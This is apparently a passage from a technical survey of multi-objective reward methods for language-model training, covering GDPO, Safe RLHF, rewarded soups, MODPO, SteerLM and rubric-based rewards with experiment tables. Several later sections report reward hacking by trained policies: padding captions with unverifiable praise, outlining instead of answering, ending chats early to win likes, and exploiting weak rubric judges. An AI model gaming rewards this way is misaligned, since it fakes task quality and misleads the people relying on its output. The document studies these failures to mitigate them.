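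Comparing A with B gives $\delta = (2, -2)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the judge calls them incomparable 53% of the time and picks each one 13% of the time. Comparing C with an answer that scores 0.9 on both attributes gives $\delta = (2, 2)$, and the judge picks C 73% of the time.

Fitting the model is harder than fitting ordinary Bradley-Terry. An incomparable label fits $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$ equally well but fits their midpoint, $(0,0)$, badly, because the options are equal there. The loss is therefore low at both ends and high in the middle, so training can settle on a suboptimal solution. Drago and colleagues prove that every model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has this problem when there are two or more objectives. For exactly two, they give a procedure that finds the best solution.

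The proof assumes, among other things, that the hidden scores are linear in known features and that the comparisons are sufficiently varied. Under these assumptions, the comparisons determine the sum of an option's scores for any number of objectives. With two objectives, they also determine the individual scores, except for the scale of the conflict between the objectives and which objective is which. A developer would need other information to tell whether a recovered objective is correctness or completeness.

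With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, because the probabilities of the judge's answers depend only on the sum and spread of the score differences. For example, differences of $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(0.58, 0.58, -1.15)$ give the same probabilities because both sum to zero and have the same standard deviation. In the first case, one option is better on the first objective, worse by the same amount on the second, and tied on the third. In the second case, it is slightly better on two objectives but worse by a larger amount on the third.

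A policy trained on the recovered scores can still be useful. If it maximises their equally weighted sum, it also maximises that of the true scores. For two objectives, any policy that is optimal for some weighting of the recovered scores is also optimal for some weighting of the true ones, though the method may miss part of the Pareto front. For three, Pareto optimality is guaranteed only for weights close to equal, and the guarantee becomes approximate further away. Beyond three, the team describe their guarantees as vacuous. Their experiments use a small grid world with two or three objectives, so they don't show whether annotators would use the "incomparable" label consistently for text. People may also choose it because a question is ambiguous or they don't know enough to judge, and the model would treat their uncertainty as a conflict between objectives.

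## Training a policy against several rewards

The rules in the previous section combine attribute scores into one reward before policy training begins. A developer can also start training with the scores still separate. The training algorithm can standardise each reward before adding it to the others, or keep one reward within a limit while maximising another. The developer can instead train one policy per reward and merge the policies, or train a single policy to produce responses with the attribute scores a user requests.

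These designs differ in what the developer can still change after training. Suppose a developer wants to offer five different balances between two objectives.

| Design | Training needed for five balances | Adjustable after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise each reward, then add | Five runs | Nothing |
| Maximise one reward under a limit on the other | Five runs | Nothing |
| Merge policies trained on single rewards | Two runs | The mix of policies |
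| Condition the policy on requested scores | One run | The requested scores |

### Standardising each reward separately

Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add the rewards first, then standardise the total within each group of responses. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this loses information. In its example, the policy writes two responses, and each can earn two yes-or-no rewards, such as one for correctness and one for format.

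| Response 1 earns | Response 2 earns | Advantages, GRPO on the total | Advantages, each reward standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | One | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Neither | Both | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| One | Both | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| One | The other | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GRPO pushes equally hard whether the better response wins on one reward or on both, because it discards the size of the gap. The NVIDIA team's method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward first and then adds the results. (The paper prints 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2, because it uses the sample standard deviation.) For response $j$, with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the group's mean and standard deviation on reward $k$, the sum is

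$$A_j = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

GDPO then standardises these sums across the whole training batch, which stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. If a batch held only the first two pairs in the table, their advantages would become ±0.63 and ±1.26, so the second pair would still count twice as much. Without this last step, training occasionally failed to converge.

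Dividing by $\sigma_k$ also changes the balance between the rewards by giving reward $k$ an effective weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$, which rises when nearly all responses in the group get the same score. Suppose half of 16 responses are correct and 15 of them are short enough. With GDPO's separate standardisation, being short enough raises a response's advantage by 4.1 and being correct raises it by 2. With GRPO on the total reward, each raises it by about 1.8 if the two rewards are unrelated. GDPO therefore heavily penalises the last few violations of an easy rule.

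The same division can amplify noise. If two responses score 0.51 and 0.49 for style and 0.9 and 0.1 for correctness, GDPO scales both gaps to the same size. Yes-or-no rewards avoid this problem because their scores never differ by tiny amounts, but scores from learned reward models often do.

GDPO doesn't always separate responses with equal totals either. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, and claim that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, the standardised rewards cancel and every advantage is zero. If a fourth response earns neither reward, the response with the rarer reward gets an advantage of 0.73 and the other two successful ones get 0.42, while GRPO gives all three 0.58.

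### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. They averaged the results over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it formatted 76.3% of its outputs correctly with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher in accuracy and 0.6 points higher in format with GDPO than with GRPO.

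A simpler fix is to keep the total but skip the division by the standard deviation, as some recent versions of GRPO do. In the two-response example, this distinguishes a win on both rewards from a win on one. But in the tool experiment, 0% of the outputs from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way had the correct format. The different reward scales may have contributed, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1. Separate standardisation removes that imbalance, so part of GDPO's advantage here could come from giving format more weight.

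For mathematics, one reward was for a correct final answer and the other was for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, followed by the share of responses over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
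| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length reward only for correct answers | 55.4%, 85.6% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |

GDPO beat GRPO in every row. In the first three rows, both methods made responses much shorter but left the model less accurate than before, though GDPO reduced accuracy less. The competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 3 points is about one problem. On the four other mathematics benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point in either direction for the two larger models. The smallest model gained more from GDPO, partly because its GRPO run began to lose accuracy after about 400 of the 500 training steps.

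The length reward was easier to earn than the correctness reward. Both methods nearly maximised it within 100 steps, while correctness fell. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, changing the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

A better remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is to give the length reward only when the answer is correct. Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each receive 1 point. With the condition, a wrong answer receives 0, a long correct answer 1 and a short correct answer 2, so a policy can't gain by giving up early on a hard problem. GDPO with these rewards produced a model that was more accurate than the original and still kept most responses under the limit.

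On programming problems, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model with GDPO and GRPO on two rewards, one for passing tests and one for short correct solutions. GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. Adding a third reward, for code that runs without errors, removed most of that advantage, though GDPO's code still had fewer bugs and exceeded the length limit less often. On the TACO benchmark, the third reward cut the share of GDPO's programs with bugs from 36.2% to 28.0% but also lowered the pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%.

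### Later tests and frozen scales

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, tested the method on image captions. Language model judges gave three continuous rewards: the share of a caption's claims that are true and useful, the share of a reference caption's claims that it covers, and the quality of its language. On DCScore, a measure of correctness and completeness, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 43.3 before training. Standardising each reward separately raised this to 52.0, while GRPO on the total reward lowered it to 38.0 and made captions about a quarter shorter. The gap is much larger than in the NVIDIA experiments, and Ye and colleagues attribute it to the total not showing which reward a caption did well on.

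*Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains Alibaba's medical assistant with rewards for factual correctness, usefulness, expert criteria, user feedback and format. It puts the rewards on a common scale by normalising each with fixed statistics, whereas GDPO recalculates the statistics for every group. It then adjusts the weights during training, giving more to weak skills and safety risks and less to rewards that overlap.

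Fixed statistics keep small gaps between rewards small. If a style reward normally has a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between 0.51 and 0.49 becomes 0.04 instead of 2. But the method then passes one combined number to GRPO, which standardises it again within the group and so reintroduces the information loss that GDPO reduces. Fixed scales and separate standardisation solve different problems. Xu and colleagues also made many other changes to their system, so the gains they report are little evidence of the effect of normalisation alone.

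Once the rewards exist, all these methods need little computation because they standardise only a few numbers. Most of the computation goes into producing the rewards, especially when a language model has to judge each response several times.

### Safe RLHF: maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

For some objectives, a developer may find it easier to set a limit than to choose a weight. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trained a policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harmfulness below a limit.

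A limit needs a score with a meaningful zero, and Bradley-Terry scores don't have one. The team's 70 annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm. They then ranked responses by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings trained a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, and the safety labels added a second term to its loss:

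$$-\log\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big), \qquad s = +1 \text{ if unsafe}, \; -1 \text{ if safe}.$$

This term pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A safe response with a cost of 1 has a loss of 1.31, and one with a cost of −1 has a loss of 0.31. The term in effect compares every response with an imaginary one whose cost is zero, which makes costs comparable across prompts.

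Let $J_R$ be the policy's average reward and $J_C$ its average cost plus a safety margin $d$. The policy should maximise $J_R$ while keeping $J_C \le 0$. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price on violating the limit:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Training alternates between the two parts. PPO updates the policy's parameters $\theta$ with the current $\lambda$, and then the multiplier moves according to

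$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies $J_C$. In the later rounds of training, the team used $d = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.04$. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the average cost is 2, then $J_C = 5$ and $\lambda$ rises to 1.22. If the average cost is −5, then $J_C = -2$ and $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Harm therefore becomes more expensive while the policy exceeds the limit and cheaper once it is safely below.

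The team started from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chat model, and ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On the evaluation prompts, many of which concerned safety, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, so it had not become safe just by refusing everything.

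Dai and colleagues also compared the first round of Safe RLHF with policies trained with fixed weights, on $R - \nu C$ for seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective but worsened the other, and even values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as judge. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do as well, because the policy that best satisfies the limit under a KL penalty is also the best policy for $R - \lambda C$ at the final $\lambda$. Safe RLHF's changing multiplier may have helped because it reached a value between those tested, or because varying the weight during training led PPO to a better policy.

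Annotators were slightly more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they made a single overall choice. But the method needs both sets of labels and, besides the usual reward model, a cost model as large as the policy.

The limit also applies only to the average. If 90 of 100 responses have a cost of −5 and the other 10 have a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which meets a limit of −3 even though one response in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues had wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead.

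Several later methods tighten or simplify the constraint. *HC-RLHF* (2025) aims to guarantee safety with high probability, *RAD* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, and *SafeDPO* (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, while *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the multiplier and applies it to models that also process images. All of these methods set the trade-off during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation, which could let a developer tighten the limit without retraining.

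### Rewarded soups: one policy per objective

Ramé and colleagues proposed an especially simple way to postpone the choice of weights. In *Rewarded soups* (2023), they start from one language model, train a separate copy on each reward, and then average the copies' parameters. With a helpful policy $\theta_H$ and a harmless policy $\theta_S$, the merged policy is

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_H + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_S,$$

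where $\lambda$ is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1. Each new value of $\lambda$ gives a different policy with no further training. The merged policy is the same size as each original, so it costs no more to run. With five objectives, the developer needs five training runs instead of one for every combination of weights that users might want.

However, averaging parameters does not average behaviour. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two parameters in turn, a copy with parameters 2 and 0.5 and a copy with 0.5 and 2 both return the input unchanged. Their average has parameters 1.25 and 1.25 and multiplies the input by about 1.56. The discrepancy nearly disappears if the copies stay close to a common starting point. Copies with parameters 1.1 and 1 and with 1 and 1.1 both multiply the input by 1.1, and their average multiplies it by 1.1025. Merging should therefore be less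 reliable after long training that moves the policies far apart.

Ramé and colleagues report that merging produced Pareto-optimal trade-offs on several large-scale tasks. They can only show this relative to the models they compared, because nobody can check every possible policy. They also found that merging can reduce the damage from a poorly specified reward, which seems plausible because adding a policy trained on another reward moves the parameters partway back from those learned under the faulty one. But if all the policies have learned to exploit the same flaw, averaging them is unlikely to remove it.

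### MODPO: several objectives without reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model or new sampling. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), Zhou and colleagues extend it to several objectives with multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which uses comparisons on one objective and a reward model for each of the others.

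Suppose the comparisons concern helpfulness and a reward model $r_S$ scores harmlessness, with weights $w_H$ and $w_S$. The best policy for the weighted reward under a KL penalty satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = w_H\,r_H(x,y) + w_S\,r_S(x,y) - c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in the log-ratio between the chosen and the rejected response. Solving for the unknown helpfulness reward and taking the same difference removes $c(x)$ and gives

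$$r_H(x,y_c)-r_H(x,y_r) = \frac{\beta\,\Delta - w_S\big[r_S(x,y_c)-r_S(x,y_r)\big]}{w_H}.$$

MODPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose the weights are equal and the policy has not yet moved from the reference model, so $\Delta = 0$. If the more helpful response also scores 2 points higher on harmlessness, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the policy strongly towards that response. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 0.13 and the push is about seven times weaker.

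Zhou and colleagues describe the method as theoretically equivalent to reinforcement learning on the weighted rewards, and more efficient in practice. The equivalence applies to the ideal optimum, but with limited data, a method that learns from a fixed set of responses can miss faults that appear only when the policy generates its own. The weights are fixed during training, so each balance between objectives requires a separate policy. The experiments covered at most three objectives and did not include mathematical reasoning or multi-turn conversations.

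### SteerLM: requesting attribute scores

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets users set the balance between attributes each time they ask a question. It trains the policy on examples that list a response's attribute scores alongside the prompt. When a user then asks for quality 9 and humour 0, the policy generates the kind of response that had those scores in training.

The method has four steps:

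1. Train a model to predict attribute scores from human ratings. Dong's team used seven attributes from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations, including quality, humour, creativity and toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 9.
2. Use this model to score the responses in other datasets, which allowed the team to add about 349,000 unrated conversations.
3. Fine-tune a language model to predict each response from the prompt and its scores. Poor responses stay in the data, labelled with their low scores.
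4. Request high-quality responses from the resulting model, score what it actually wrote, and fine-tune it again with those scores.

The fourth step corrects some of the policy's mistakes. If the policy is asked for quality 9 but writes a mediocre response that the predictor rates 5, the response becomes an example of quality 5.

SteerLM is trained by ordinary next-word prediction on stored text, without reinforcement learning. For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B this way in just 800 steps. In the original SteerLM experiments, GPT-4 graded responses to 80 prompts. A 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT-3.5's total, and an open model trained with RLHF scored 94.2%. The models had different base networks and training data, so this comparison doesn't show that conditioning works better than RLHF.

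A request for a score is also no guarantee of getting it. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that the original method never enforces the requested attributes. Their SteerLM 2.0 samples several responses and trains the policy toward the distribution it should have, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y\mid a,x)\;\propto\;P(a\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x).$$

Suppose two responses are equally likely before any request, and the attribute model gives the first a 60% chance of having the requested scores and the second a 20% chance. After the request, the policy should write the first response three times as often as the second.

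When users request unusual combinations of scores, the policy has few examples to imitate. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that few responses are helpful but incorrect. Users can also make requests that the developer would rather refuse. Dong and colleagues present high toxicity as useful for video game characters, but the same setting would let anyone ask a general assistant for abuse.

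Later evidence on SteerLM's stability is mixed. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that SteerLM moved far from its starting model and reached a very high perplexity, a sign of unnatural text, while DPO stayed close. The paper tested its own version of SteerLM, trained with a different procedure, so the original may behave better. *Steerable by Design* (2026) still used the basic format as a baseline for newer control methods, fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 361,018 conversations with SteerLM-style attribute lists.

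### When another reward restrains hacking

Adding a second reward helps against reward hacking if the trick that raises the first reward lowers the second. Ye and colleagues showed this in their caption experiments by removing one part of their reward at a time. In the next table, CaptionQA measures how well another model can answer questions about an image from its caption alone, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

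| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Length relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 1.0 |
| All rewards | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 1.5 |
| Without language quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 2.9 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 1.2 |
| Without the visibility rule | 39.2 | 63.5 | −85.7 | 1.8 |

Without the reward for language quality, captions became nearly three times as long as the original model's. They scored slightly better on DCScore and CaptionQA but did much worse in direct comparisons, so the first two measures alone would have made the language reward look harmful. The coverage reward added little. Its apparent benefit on CapArena is about as large as the gap between two scores, −12.0 and −19.0, that the paper gives for what seems to be the same model.

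Adding rewards does not help if the same exploit raises all of them. The visibility rule counts a claim as useful only if a person could point to what it describes in the image. Without the rule, the policy filled its captions with remarks about serenity, harmony and the beauty of nature. These remarks read well and are hard to prove wrong, so they raised the language reward without lowering the correctness reward much. Similarly, most of ArmoRM's attribute scores rose with verbosity, and adding several scores that share a bias strengthens the incentive to exploit it.

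A new reward can also create a new shortcut. Captions with fewer claims contain fewer mistakes, and without a length rule, the captions shrank to about 60% of their original length. An upper limit alone did not prevent this, so Ye and colleagues had to withhold the language reward from any caption less than half as long as the reference. In the NVIDIA experiments, the length reward was meant to prevent padding, but a policy could earn it with any short answer, right or wrong.

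Xu and colleagues encountered both problems in medicine. Their criteria rewarded covering important facts, and policies learned to write long, repetitive answers, so the team added a reward for useful information per unit of length. They also describe how a policy that only maximises the predicted chance that users will click "like" becomes friendlier in tone but less helpful. It may also end conversations early or say "Bye!" up to four times as often.

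A developer can look for such shortcuts before training by identifying the worst response that would still get the full new reward. With a length limit, that response is a short wrong answer. With a reward for error-free code, it is a program that runs and does nothing. Giving the new reward only when the response also meets the main objective removes both shortcuts, provided the main objective is hard to fake. An automatic check of a mathematical answer usually meets that condition, but a learned score for correctness may not, and a policy that exploits the score's errors would then get both rewards.

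## Rubrics and written critiques

A reward model that scores a broad attribute such as correctness must infer what a correct answer to a particular question would contain. A rubric states this explicitly as a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. A language model judge checks a response against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Earlier systems applied the same written rules to every prompt. DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Constitutional AI, both from 2022, trained chat assistants on general principles, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) did something similar for safety. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that this approach assumes a fixed list can cover everything that matters. Prompt-specific rubrics avoid that assumption but require writing a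 new list for every prompt.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they phrase as faults the response avoids. A rubric for the Everest question might look like this:

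| Criterion | Weight | Terse answer | Friendly answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that water boils at about 70 °C | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Gives low air pressure as the reason | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Mentions a practical consequence | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids false claims | 0.9 | Met | Not met |

The terse answer scores 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 and the friendly one 2.0/2.9 = 0.69. The pasta sentence gets credit for mentioning a consequence even though its claim is false, and only the last criterion offsets that credit.

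If a rubric's only criterion is that the final answer matches a known solution, the formula reduces to the automatic check that developers use in mathematics. Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

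### One criterion at a time or the whole list

Gunjal's team also tried giving the judge the whole list at once, with a label for each criterion's importance, and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. Separate verdicts show which criteria a response failed and let the developer set the weights, but they can require many more calls to the judge. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, a separate call for each criterion means 120 calls per prompt instead of 16. Later teams reduced the number of calls by asking for all the verdicts in one call.

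When the judge gives one rating for the whole list, it decides how to weigh the criteria. It might give the friendly answer a 3 because it makes a false claim, or an 8 because it meets the other criteria, and the rating alone doesn't show why. Even so, Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with whole-list ratings, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

### Rubrics as Rewards in medicine and science

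The team, from the data company Scale AI, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini to judge its responses.

The comparison policies learned from the same judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. None learned from a trained reward model, so the experiment compares rubrics only with simpler ways of using a judge. Whole-list rubric rewards improved on plain ratings by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so some of the larger gain may come from learning which flaws this judge doesn't penalize. This could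 affect the GPQA-Diamond result much less, because its answers are multiple-choice.

A smaller experiment compared sources of criteria. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
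| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubric and the reference answer each added about 8 points alone, and together they added about 12, so they seem to supply some of the same information. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat ratings against a reference answer by 0.3 points in the table, though they write that it performs significantly better. The more useful finding is that a language model shown a good answer wrote criteria about as effective as the physicians'.

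Two refinements to the rubrics, pitfalls and importance labels, did not help. In a further test, the full rubrics gave 37.2%, the same as rubrics without pitfalls, while rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%. The team suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write are too vague to penalise the actual mistakes.

### Checklists compared with trained reward models

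Viswanathan and colleagues did make the comparison with reward models. They took 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a checklist for each. They first gave it answers from four smaller models and had it list the ways a response could fail, which worked better than deriving the checklist from the instruction alone.

The same 72-billion-parameter model graded each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 grades per item. Language models are poor at checks such as whether a text contains the letter R three times, so for these the model also wrote a small program, and the team averaged the program's result with the grade. They used the weighted totals to choose the better of two responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on them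 with DPO. They trained other versions of the model on pairs ranked by Skywork's 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model, by ArmoRM, or by the 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

| Source of the choices | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, 27B | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
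| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses obey explicit constraints, and the other two benchmarks test general helpfulness (the AlpacaEval column corrects for length). Only the checklist improved all four scores. But Skywork scored higher than the checklist on both general benchmarks, by more than 4 points on AlpacaEval, so the claim in the paper's title holds for following detailed instructions but not for alignment in general.

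The last two rows are the best evidence for the checklist itself, because they use the same judge. The programs account for some of the difference on FollowBench, where the score without them was 73.8. On RewardBench, the checklist ranked responses less accurately overall than the trained reward models did, especially on safety, where it scored 71.4% and Skywork scored 93.0%. The safety result is unsurprising, since a checklist derived from a harmful request may well list what would fulfil it.

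Grading took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Using five grades per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. In an early case of reward hacking, the trained model sometimes outlined a response instead of writing it. The team then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring a direct answer without off-topic material.

### Judge error and missing criteria

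The friendly Everest answer could score highest in two ways. If the judge overlooks the false pasta claim, it will mark all four criteria as met and give the answer 1.0. If the rubric has no criterion about false claims, even a perfect judge will give the friendly answer 1.0 and the terse one 0.85.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

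Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so late in training the policy appeared to be learning mostly how to exploit the judge. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Consistent with this, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 with the weak judge and then fell, but kept rising with the strong one.

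The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the response didn't state, and in the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind, which is the most common.

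Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper sign that training had stopped helping. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. When the weak judge was used for training, its own reward was still near its maximum at the end, so it didn't show that training had stopped helping.

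The results on missing criteria are more troubling. When given the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to its starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

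Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics are weighted. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90% of the weight, while criteria that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried only 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is easier than listing every way it could mislead. Physicians' rubrics also favor inclusion, which carries 76% of the weight in HealthBench. This may be why the policy's HealthBench score rose even as the panel came to like its answers less.

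This evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and they may penalise length more than patients would. But the loss of factual correctness is harder to attribute to the judges' preferences.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can learn to exploit a criterion that counts at every training step. For example, if a tidy bulleted summary satisfies "well organised", the policy can learn to open every answer with one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria at every step and calculates the reward from the rest. It always keeps at least three criteria, and it uses the same subset for all responses to a prompt because GRPO compares those responses with one another. The judge still checks the full list in one call, so the method adds no judge calls.

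On average, the shortcut still pays. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies every response's expected advantage by $1-f$, which leaves their order unchanged. What differs is the noise. If $\delta_k$ is the gap between a response's verdict on criterion $k$ and the average verdict in its group, the advantage varies from step to step with variance

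$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2.$$

Suppose a response leads its group by 4 points and each relevant $\delta_k$ is 1. At $f = 0.5$, the variance is 4 if one criterion with weight 4 provides the lead, but 1 if four criteria with weight 1 each provide it. Dropout should therefore slow tricks aimed at one criterion more than it slows broad improvement, though the team offers this only as an intuition.

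They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a gold judge on prompts from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. The next table gives the peak gold score and the average over steps 400 to 600.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
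|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly limits the damage from training too long. Peak scores are similar with and without it, so a developer who can recognise the peak and stop there gains little from dropout. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

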